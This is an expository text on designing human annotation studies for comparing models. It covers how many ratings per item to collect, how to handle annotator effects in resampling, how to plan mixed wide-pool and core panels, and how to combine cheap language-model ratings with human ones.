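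Total variation needs many ratings per item because, with few, chance differences hide real ones. Suppose 45% of people call a comment toxic, while model A labels it toxic 45% of the time and model B 55%. With five human ratings and five responses per model, the average gap between the human share and the model's share is 0.245 for A and 0.258 for B. With a hundred of each, the gaps are 0.056 and 0.105. This clearer difference between the models more than makes up for having a twentieth as many items.

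Accuracy uses only the most common label, so extra ratings per item improve the comparison less and losing items harms it more. In one set of simulations based on the toxicity data, with a total of 2,500 ratings, A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs at one rating per item and in 65% at ten. At a hundred ratings per item, only 25 items were left and A was ahead in 41% of runs, with many of the others presumably tied. A did better on total variation in 86% of runs at one rating per item, about 77% at ten and 87% at 250. Even for that metric, one rating per item worked about as well as 250 in this case, and small numbers of ratings above one worked worst.

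#### How far to trust the large values of K

The K in brackets is the best of those tried, and a smaller K might also be enough. At these values of K, the ratings cover very few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover eight comments, and 500 ratings at 500 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because the same process degrades B on every item. Real models tend to fail on particular subjects, such as sarcasm or religious jokes, and eight comments can easily miss them.

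The two Jobs rows are the least convincing because the fitted model makes nearly all the tweets alike. On question 1, the share of people choosing the most common answer averages 71% and typically varies by only about one percentage point from tweet to tweet, so one tweet can represent all 2,000. Pandita and colleagues checked the fit by comparing average label shares, which wouldn't reveal that the model had lost the differences between tweets.

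#### Numerical ratings

Numerical ratings can require much larger budgets. Homan, Korn and colleagues concluded in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. They fitted the simulator to seven datasets and degraded B by shifting its average response to each item by a random amount between −ε and ε, on a scale from 0 to 1.

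Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean. With this metric, the toxicity data required 500 ratings when the difference between the models, ε, was 0.2, 2,000 when it was 0.1 and 10,000 when it was 0.05. A set of tweets about Brexit required 10,000 ratings at ε = 0.2 and 100,000 at ε = 0.1, and no budget tested was enough at ε = 0.05. Halving ε therefore multiplied the required number of ratings by at least four, as the square-root rule for standard errors would suggest.

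At ε = 0.1, 100 ratings per item gave the best results on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, a hate speech dataset, ten or fewer were best. Homan and colleagues argue that the "wins" metric benefits more from extra items than from extra ratings, because a slightly more precise score rarely changes which model wins an item. Their results on the fitted datasets only partly support this. For "wins", smaller numbers of ratings per item were best at ε = 0.2, but 100 were best on the same six datasets at ε = 0.1.

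### The case for one label per item

By contrast, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, if the budget is large enough, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. The alternative is to collect m labels for each of fewer items and take a majority vote. The proof assumes that each item has a correct label, the one most of the annotator population would choose, and that a random annotator gives this label with probability q, which is above one half.

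If each label is correct with probability q, the better model's measured lead is 2q − 1 times its true lead. At q = 0.7, single labels preserve 40% of the lead. A majority vote of three labels is correct 78.4% of the time and preserves 57%, which is 42% more. But with the same total number of labels, collecting three per item leaves a third as many items, which increases the noise in the average by a factor of √3, or 73%. The vote never increases the measured lead by more than 50%, whatever the value of q, so labeling more items once is always better than taking a vote of three on fewer items.

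The full proof covers any odd number of labels and holds even when the classifiers make mistakes on the same difficult items as the annotators, but it applies only to large enough budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and label quality by computer, and one label per item was consistently best.

They also list cases where several labels per item may be better. If the worse model has learned the annotators' mistakes, for instance by training on part of the test set, single labels can favor it, and a majority vote can correct this. Several labels may also be better for measuring a classifier's exact accuracy, or when new items are expensive. At q = 0.7, an item with three labels is worth about two items with one label each (1.42² ≈ 2.02), so three labels become cheaper once finding an item costs about as much as one label. This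 is more likely with medical scans than with social media comments, where an extra item is nearly free.

### Majority label or full distribution

Most of the conflict between the two recommendations comes from their different targets. Suppose 30% of people would call each of a thousand comments toxic. Model A predicts 30% for every comment, and model B predicts 0%. Both choose the majority label every time, so they are equally good under Dorner and Hardt's target, and collecting more labels should not reveal a difference between them. But B is useless to a platform that wants to know how divided its users are, because it predicts no disagreement, while A predicts the split exactly.

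Dorner and Hardt accept this limit. They recommend single labels for ranking classifiers by accuracy, and several labels for understanding how people disagree.

Scoring models by simple agreement with single ratings can favor the wrong model when the target is the full distribution. On a comment that splits annotators 70–30, a model that always outputs the majority label agrees with a random annotator 70% of the time, while a model that outputs "toxic" exactly as often as people do agrees only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. This problem doesn't arise in the simulator because its model B is always a noisier version of A.

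However, a study of full distributions doesn't always need many ratings per item. If both models state probabilities, the difference between their KL divergences from the human distribution P is

KL(P, Q_B) − KL(P, Q_A) = Σ P(m) log(Q_A(m) / Q_B(m)),

where Q_A(m) and Q_B(m) are the probabilities they give to label m. As in the training loss, P is only a weight here, so a single random rating y gives an unbiased estimate, log(Q_A(y) / Q_B(y)). The inflation that small samples cause in KL scores is the same for both models and cancels. With independent annotators and cheap items, the most precise comparison again comes from one rating on each of as many items as possible.

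Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves this case out. Its models give K responses each instead of probabilities, so raising K also makes the models' own distributions clearer. In practice, a model's probabilities are often available, or one can ask it the same question hundreds of times at little cost. Many human ratings per item are still necessary for metrics such as total variation, which use the absolute gap on each item. They are also necessary for finding individual comments where a model's estimate of human disagreement is wrong.

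### One strict annotator

All of these results assume that ratings of different items are independent, as if each annotator rated only one item. A small example shows how much this assumption can matter.

A platform tests two models on 100 borderline comments. Model A calls them all harmless and model B calls them all toxic. Five annotators rate every comment. One strict annotator calls all 100 toxic, and the other four call none toxic. To estimate how reliable A's advantage is, an analyst resamples the data many times, using one rating per comment.

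If the analyst draws an annotator separately for each comment, about 20 of the 100 ratings come from the strict annotator, and the chance that B beats A is less than one in a billion. If the analyst instead draws one annotator and uses that person's ratings for all the comments, the strict annotator is drawn in a fifth of the resamples, and B wins each of those by 100 to 0.

The second answer is the right one if the platform wants to know what would happen with new annotators, because people like the strict annotator may make up a fifth of the population. Drawing three annotators and taking a majority vote reduces B's chance of winning to 10%, and drawing five reduces it to 6%, but rating more comments without adding annotators doesn't reduce it.

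An annotator's strictness affects the comparison here because one model is stricter than the other. If each model called 50 of the comments toxic and the two models never agreed, the strict annotator would side with A on 50 comments and with B on the other 50, so general strictness would cancel out. A tendency to object to one kind of comment, such as those with swearing, would not cancel out if one model flagged more of them than the other.

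### Three ways to resample

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of shared annotators on real ratings. Instead of drawing ratings from a fitted formula, they applied a bootstrap to actual ratings, under three schemes:

- **S1, tracked annotators.** Draw the items, then draw one set of annotators and use their ratings of all the items. This requires a crossed design such as DICES-350.
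- **S2, untracked annotators.** Draw the items, then draw annotators separately for each item from the people who rated it. The same person's ratings of different items no longer stay together.
- **S3, tracked within batches.** Draw batches of items that the same people rated, then draw items and one set of annotators within each batch. This suits the Stanford toxicity data, with its batches of 20 comments.

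Each scheme generates the human ratings and both models' responses. Model A's responses are a fresh resample of human ratings of the same items, and model B's are a second resample with a fraction ε of the ratings changed at random.

On DICES-350, with 5,000 ratings and ε = 0.3, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when annotators were untracked and 0.045 when they were tracked, so both were significant, the second barely. On the toxicity data, tracking annotators raised the smallest budget that gave a significant difference in accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500. With ε = 0.2, some of the differences were larger. The next table gives the smallest significant budgets. Label-share error is the average absolute difference between a model's label shares and the human ones. F1 combines two kinds of labeling error into one score.

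| Dataset and metric | ε = 0.3, untracked | ε = 0.3, tracked | ε = 0.2, untracked | ε = 0.2, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | none up to 50,000 |
| DICES-350, F1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| DICES-350, label-share error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, label-share error | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

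So a team that ignored who gave each rating could plan a study several times too small. The exact multiples are uncertain because the tested budgets are widely spaced, at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The fivefold increase for accuracy on the toxicity data could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

The best number of ratings per item also rose with tracking, from 40 to 100 for label-share error on DICES-350 and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. The DICES-350 increase makes sense because extra ratings per item in a crossed design come from extra people, which reduces the effect of any one person's strictness. The toxicity increase is harder to interpret because only five people rated each batch, so 20 draws repeat each person about four times. It isn't evidence that a real study would do best with 20 different people per comment.

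The simulated models probably exaggerate the effect as well. Because A and B consist of resampled human ratings, tracking gives each its own panel, which may be strict or lenient. A real model has no such panel, and both models in a real study are compared with the same human ratings. The direction of the result should hold wherever annotators have lasting tendencies that favor one model, but its size depends on the two models as much as on the annotators.

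### When annotators prefer different models

In many studies, annotators rate the models' outputs directly instead of labeling comments. A lenient annotator who rates only model A's outputs then gives A an unfair advantage. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, looked for designs that avoid such problems. They had professional translators rate translations from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three translators rating every output. They then simulated smaller studies by choosing subsets of these ratings. They judged designs by the chance that every significant difference in one simulated study would have the same direction in another.

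They strongly recommend that the same annotator rate all the systems' translations of a given document, so that the annotator's leniency cancels out. They also recommend giving annotators equal workloads and, at a fixed budget, collecting one rating per output so that the study can cover more documents. The advice to collect one rating per output agrees with Dorner and Hardt, on a quite different task, where the target is an average quality score. However, the simulated studies drew on only six or seven translators per language pair, so they show how stable a ranking is within that pool, not how new translators would rate the systems.

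When every annotator rates every model, differences in the annotators' leniency cancel out of the comparison, but differences in their taste do not. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study of emoji summaries, all three annotators rated the outputs of eight language models for the same 290 sentences. A conventional test, which treats the sentences as the sample, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treats the annotators as the sample found none. Claude-3-Haiku ranked first when one annotator was left out and last when a different one was. This was partly because one annotator strongly preferred outputs with more emojis and another did not.

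With only three annotators, the second test can detect only huge differences, so the models may still differ in quality. Rating more sentences wouldn't show whether they do, because the error from annotators' differing tastes shrinks only with the number of annotators. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that 27 annotators would give a reliable ranking with the same sentences, and that three never would, even with 500,000 sentences. The number needed is probably higher than 27, because their estimate seems to treat all of the observed spread between the models' average ratings as real, when the annotators' differing tastes could account for all of it.

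### Data without annotator identifiers

An analyst can track annotators only if the dataset records which ratings came from the same person. Without that information, each of the strict annotator's 100 comments would show one "toxic" and four "not toxic" ratings, just as it would if a different person had objected to each comment. A's victory would be secure only in the second case, but the analyst would have to use the untracked scheme and couldn't tell whether its tiny p-value was justified. The analyst also couldn't leave out one annotator at a time, compare the models separately for each annotator, or estimate how much of the variance comes from general tendencies. These limits apply to ChaosNLI, which has 100 ratings per item but no annotator identifiers.

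*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a test for such data that addresses a related question, whether a language model can replace a human annotator. Two earlier tests require the same people to rate every item, but 11 of the 20 datasets examined in the paper don't meet this condition. The new test uses a bootstrap that draws items, draws three human ratings of each, and replaces one of the three with the model's answer. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, disagreement within these sets of three rises by less than 10%.

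This procedure never uses identifiers, so it resamples annotators the same way the untracked scheme does. In a simulation, Omar and colleagues varied the number of items per annotator from one to all, and the pass rates hardly changed. This is reassuring only if annotators are interchangeable, because the simulated annotators seem to have differed only by chance and so had no lasting tendencies that identifiers could help detect. In a separate simulation, the annotators did have personal biases and the new test still did better than the earlier ones, but every annotator rated every item. If a small panel has strong tendencies, a pass shows that the model fits in with those annotators, and new ones might judge it differently.

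Researchers can publish annotator identifiers without names by giving each annotator an arbitrary number that stays the same across all the items that person rated. If the numbering restarts with each batch, the third scheme is still possible, but readers can't tell which annotators worked on several batches.

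## Combining a wide pool with a densely rated core

A study can have many people give a few ratings each, while a small core group rates one common set of items and later rates some of them again. The wide pool is a good sample of the population. The core shows how often people contradict themselves and which reactions tend to go together. Saravanan and colleagues have a similar arrangement in mind, with single ratings as the default and repeats on a smaller subset.

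### What a pilot has to measure

The right size for each part depends on how much annotators differ and how noisy their ratings are, and a pilot can estimate both. For example, 30 people from the intended population could each rate the same 25 comments as toxic or not, then rate five of them again a week later, for a total of 900 ratings.

Because everyone rated the same comments, no annotator looks strict just from having seen harsher comments. The variance of the 30 annotators' average ratings estimates σ_A² + σ_E²/25. If that variance is 0.023, and σ_E², the variance left after removing comment and annotator averages, is 0.151, then σ_A² is 0.023 − 0.151/25 = 0.017, and ρ is 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.151) = 0.10.

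The repeat ratings separate the residual variance into noise and lasting reactions to particular comments. For yes-or-no ratings, the noise variance is half the rate at which people contradict themselves. If that rate is 14%, noise accounts for 0.07 of the 0.151 residual variance and lasting reactions for the other 0.081. If nearly all of it were noise, a personal filter could learn little beyond a person's general strictness, and the core would hardly be worth collecting.

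For a standard error of 0.12 on a comment that splits people 70–30, the number of ratings per comment, K, must be about 0.21/0.12² ≈ 15. If recruiting an annotator costs as much as ten ratings, the cost formula puts the best number of ratings per annotator, R, between 9 and 10. Rating 600 comments with R = 10 then takes A = 600 × 15 / 10 = 900 annotators.

Thirty people give only a rough estimate of ρ, with a standard error of about 0.03. The true value could easily be 0.04, which would make the best R about 15, or 0.16, which would make it about 7. Keeping R at 10 would waste less than 5% of the budget in either case.

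A pilot is a less reliable guide to finer decisions, such as which items should get extra ratings. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested this kind of allocation for comparing AI systems and found that it helped on only some datasets. On one dataset, an allocation made each system's score more accurate but made the study more likely to pick the wrong system as best. Where no relevant human ratings exist yet, the paper recommends sorting responses into bands by an automatic score and sampling each band in proportion to its size.

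### A plan for 12,000 ratings

Suppose the platform can pay for 12,000 ratings of its 600 comments. In the mixed plan, 900 people rate ten comments each, which gives every comment 15 ratings. Another 30 people all rate the same 80 comments and then rate 20 of them again, so each person gives 100 ratings. The table compares this plan with two uniform designs, using the variances from the pilot.

| | Mixed plan | 1,200 people × 10 | 120 people × 100 |
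|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per comment | 15 (45 on shared comments) | 20 | 20 |
| Standard error for a 70–30 comment | 0.12 (0.07 on shared comments) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standard error of the overall average | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Reliability of one person's average | 0.53 (0.90 in the core) | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Comments that two people share | 0.17 on average (80 in the core) | 0.17 | 17 |
| Repeat ratings | 600 | 0 | 0 |

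The mixed plan estimates the overall average nearly as precisely as the 1,200-person design and about twice as precisely as the 120-person design. The 120-person design is best for building personal filters for a fixed panel of users, but it provides only a small sample of everyone else. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about six members among the 120 people, compared with 60 among 1,200.

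Without repeat ratings, neither uniform design can separate an annotator's lasting reaction to a comment from noise. Either design could set aside some ratings for repeats, but repeats should come after a delay, and it is much easier to bring back 30 people a week later than 1,200.

The core also helps to show which comments divide people in the same way. All 30 members rate every shared comment, so each of the 3,160 possible pairs has 30 people who rated both comments. With 120 people, an average of only 3.3 rate both comments in a given pair, and with 1,200 people the average is 0.3. Even with 30 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, so only strong patterns, or patterns that recur over many pairs, are visible.

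The three designs contain equally many ratings but differ in cost. If recruiting each person costs as much as ten ratings, the 1,200-person design costs as much as 24,000 ratings, the mixed plan 21,300 and the 120-person design 13,200. For the cost of the 1,200-person design, the platform could hire 218 people to give 100 ratings each. That would raise the effective number of ratings for the overall average from 1,100 with 120 people to 2,000, still far below the 6,300 from 1,200 people.

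#### Analyzing the two parts

It is simplest to estimate the overall average from the wide pool and use the core for what the pool can't show. Averaging all 12,000 ratings together would make the estimate worse, because the 30 core members supply a quarter of the ratings and their personal strictness would strongly influence the result. The effective number of ratings would fall from about 4,700 for the wide pool alone to about 2,900. The 80 shared comments would also get 35% of the weight, although they are only 13% of the comments.

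The 600 repeats estimate the average rate of self-contradiction with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, or slightly more if some people are much less consistent than others. They are too few to classify individual comments. Even if all 30 people repeated the same 20 comments, the estimate of τ, the persistent disagreement, could have a standard error of 0.18 on an evenly split comment. The guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires about 9,000 repeats per comment to sort all 600 comments correctly with 95% confidence, when each comment's τ is at least 0.2 from the dividing line. That figure is much too cautious for planning, but 30 repeats per comment are clearly not enough.

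The formula for τ subtracts the square of the comment's average score, and sampling error makes that square too large on average. The estimate of τ is too low by (1 − μ²)/K as a result, or about 0.07 for an evenly split comment with 15 single ratings. The analyst should correct this bias, because averaging over many comments doesn't remove it.

The core annotators were willing to come back, and they may not be typical. The analyst can compare their average on the 80 shared comments with the wide pool's, but the difference has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the analyst could easily miss a gap of five points.

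### Making annotators overlap

We can't measure how often two annotators agree if they never rate the same item. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI systems, six people each labeled 30 responses, working in three separate pairs. As a result, only three of the 15 possible pairs shared any responses. Assigning the same 90 responses differently could have given every pair six in common without changing anyone's workload.

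A language model labeled all 90 responses, so each of the six people could also be compared with it. Overall, they agreed with it 86.7% of the time. This is weak evidence of how often they would agree with each other, because two people who each match the model on 87% of the same yes-or-no labels could match each other on anywhere from 74% to 100% of them.

*RITE* (2026), which tests how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, used a more balanced scheme. Six people formed all 20 possible groups of three, and each group rated five of the 100 test runs. Each person therefore rated 50 runs, and each pair had 20 in common. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) instead used one common block, like the core of the mixed plan. Three analysts all rated the same 100 items, and each rated about 50 others alone, for a total of 250 items and about 450 ratings.

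A few dozen shared items give only an imprecise estimate of agreement between two annotators. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two people with 40 articles in common agreed on 75% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Pooling three pairs, with 120 comparisons in all, gave 0.74 and narrowed the interval to 0.60–0.85. Small overlaps between many pairs are therefore useful for estimating average agreement but not for judging individual annotators. Kappa also requires the same two people to rate every item, so a table with gaps needs a different measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

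Software can plan the overlap in advance. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that calculates workloads, assigns shared and repeated items, and ignores pairs of annotators with too few items in common. It scores each annotator by a mix of agreement with others and agreement with their own earlier ratings. In a project on Chinese news, replacing a low-scoring annotator with a high-scoring one raised the average alpha from 0.396 to 0.465. Some increase is almost inevitable when the person who disagrees most leaves. If that person's repeat ratings are consistent, the study has removed a point of view rather than noise.

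#### Testing a model with little or no overlap

Some questions don't require annotators to overlap. Omar and colleagues' test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator needs at least three ratings per item, which can come from any annotators, and about 100 items are often enough. They tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination.

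A model can pass this test and still fail to match a minority group's ratings, so Omar and colleagues suggest repeating the test within each group. In the mixed plan, a group that makes up 10% of the wide pool would supply three or more ratings for only about 110 of the 600 comments, which is barely enough to repeat the test.

Carefully choosing which items people rate can reduce the number of ratings needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a language model's scores agree with people's. Its method draws 20 random sets of items and calculates how well the model agrees with other language models on each. People then rate the set on which this agreement is closest to its value over all items. Across 15 datasets, the method had an average error 18.7% lower than random selection and needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. The method assumes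 that a set that is typical for models is also typical for people, which may not hold on subjects where models and people react differently.

### Choosing whom to ask next

An adaptive study decides who rates what as the ratings come in. In 2024, Golazizian and colleagues proposed training a model on ratings from a small group, then adapting it to each new person using a few of that person's ratings. Van der Meer and colleagues proposed that year choosing the annotator as well as the item, for instance by looking for people likely to hold a minority view.

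A densely rated core makes it easier to choose which comments newcomers should rate. Suppose the core suggests that half of readers are strict and half lenient. On one comment, 90% of strict readers and 20% of lenient ones say "toxic". A newcomer who also says "toxic" has an 82% chance of being strict, and after three such answers on similar comments the chance is 99%. On a comment that 50% of strict readers and 40% of lenient ones call toxic, a "toxic" answer raises the chance only to 56%.

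This procedure can find only differences that appear among the core annotators. If 5% of the population holds a view, there is a 21% chance that nobody in a core of 30 people holds it. Newcomers should therefore also rate a few randomly chosen comments, because these ratings can show that a newcomer fits none of the known types.

Seeking out dissenters also distorts label distributions. Suppose 20% of people are sensitive and call a comment toxic 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. The true share of toxic labels is 32%, but if half of the chosen annotators are sensitive, the observed share is 50%. Weights like those in PAIR correct the share to 32% but reduce the effective sample size of 100 ratings to about 74. Calculating these weights requires that everyone had some chance of selection and that the study recorded each person's chance.

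For this reason, an adaptive study should keep some of its budget for random selection. For wildlife data, where researchers choose items rather than people, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) likewise recommends dividing the budget between actively chosen training labels and representative evaluation labels, and reporting the split. In the studies it reviewed, the budget almost never included the cost of evaluation labels.

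### Adding cheap ratings from models

A language model can rate every item at little cost. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine such ratings with a small number of human ones through tensor factorization. This extends matrix factorization to a three-way table of AI systems, prompts and raters. The quality of system i on prompt j, as rater k sees it, is

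Ψᵢⱼₖ = Σ Θᵢᵣ Aⱼᵣ Γₖᵣ,

where the sum runs over a small number of skills r. Θ is how good the system is at a skill, A is how much the prompt calls for it, and Γ is how much the rater values it.

The method first estimates Θ and A from the automatic ratings. It then holds them fixed and uses the human ratings only to learn what people value. In the experiments, this meant estimating ten numbers plus the cutoffs between answer options. On BigGen Bench, a language benchmark, 10% of the human ratings, fewer than one for every two prompts, were enough to distinguish some AI systems from each other within a category of prompts. The method also closely predicted the average scores of systems for which it had no human ratings.

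The method's main limitation for studying disagreement is that it treats all people as a single rater, so it can't recover individual tendencies. It also can't represent every label distribution on a five-point scale, because the predicted distribution depends on a single quality score. Suppose everyone gives one answer a 3, while half of people give another answer a 1 and half give it a 5. The model can easily predict much the same spread of ratings for both answers.

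The method can also miss whatever the automatic raters miss. If mockery of a religion affects none of their ratings, the estimated skills leave it out, and the human ratings can't correct this while those estimates stay fixed. An optional last step adjusts everything to the human data, but it needs more human ratings per prompt and makes the method's confidence intervals invalid. Even without that step, the intervals ignore errors from the first stage. Maia Polo and colleagues consider these errors negligible because automatic ratings are cheap to collect in bulk. Collecting many ratings does make random error negligible, but it doesn't remove errors that all the automatic raters share.

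*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models. Using the design effect formula with models in place of repeated ratings, the nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.56, among the most accurate models it tested.

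High agreement with the majority can also hide a failure to notice disagreement. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) asked models to check pairs of sentences for a grammar test. When they had to choose one sentence from each pair, the models agreed with the human majority on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the problem pairs, while one person caught 47%.

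#### Correcting the models with human ratings

A safer way to use model ratings is to estimate their average error and subtract it. Suppose a model labels 24% of the 600 comments toxic. If the human share is five points higher than the model's on a random sample of comments that people have also rated, the corrected estimate is 29%. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) uses this kind of estimator to measure totals from administrative texts, and the estimator stays unbiased however biased the model is. But the correction depends on who supplies the human ratings. If only five strict annotators do, their strictness carries over in full to the corrected estimate, and extra model ratings don't reduce it.

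The sample also has to cover all kinds of items. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts rated answers to 22 of 179 questions and found an advantage of 24.9 points for one of two sets of answers. Questions on which an automatic judge found a large gap between the answers were overrepresented among the 22. Correcting for this gave an estimate of 15.5 points for all 179 questions, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval is so wide because only two expert-rated questions represented the 88 on which the judge found no gap.

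Several human ratings per item are needed to find out why models and people disagree. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three language models all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The models may share a bias, but each comparison had only one human vote, and some of those votes may be ones that most people would disagree with. Collecting ten or more votes on a random subset of the comparisons would help distinguish between the two explanations.

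### Signs that a design is failing

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, mainly because the annotators differed rather than the texts. When agreement depends on who annotates, that is a problem that calls for more annotators per text, or clearer instructions if the annotators had understood the task differently.

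A simple check is to leave out each annotator in turn and recompute the result. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator was left out. If leaving out one annotator changes the result noticeably, the study has too few annotators or one of them supplied too many of the ratings.

Actual workloads often differ from planned ones, so the analyst should recalculate w, the workload of the annotator who gave a typical rating, during collection. If w for the 9,000 ratings from the wide pool is 60 instead of 10, the effective number of ratings falls from 4,700 to 1,300, and the study should limit how many more ratings the busiest annotators can give and recruit new annotators.

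A large dataset can also have almost no overlap. *ReFigBench* (2026) collected 4,270 human comparisons of reconstructed figures, but only 154 of the pairs had more than one annotator. Annotators agreed on 59.1% of these, and with so few pairs the true rate could be from about 51% to 67%.

A low alpha is harder to interpret when a label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared coders on 100 texts from each of several earlier studies. In four of these studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 although coders agreed more than 85% of the time. With so few positive texts, changing a single label can move alpha a lot. The remedy is to add texts that are likely to be positive, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, before concluding that the annotators are at fault.
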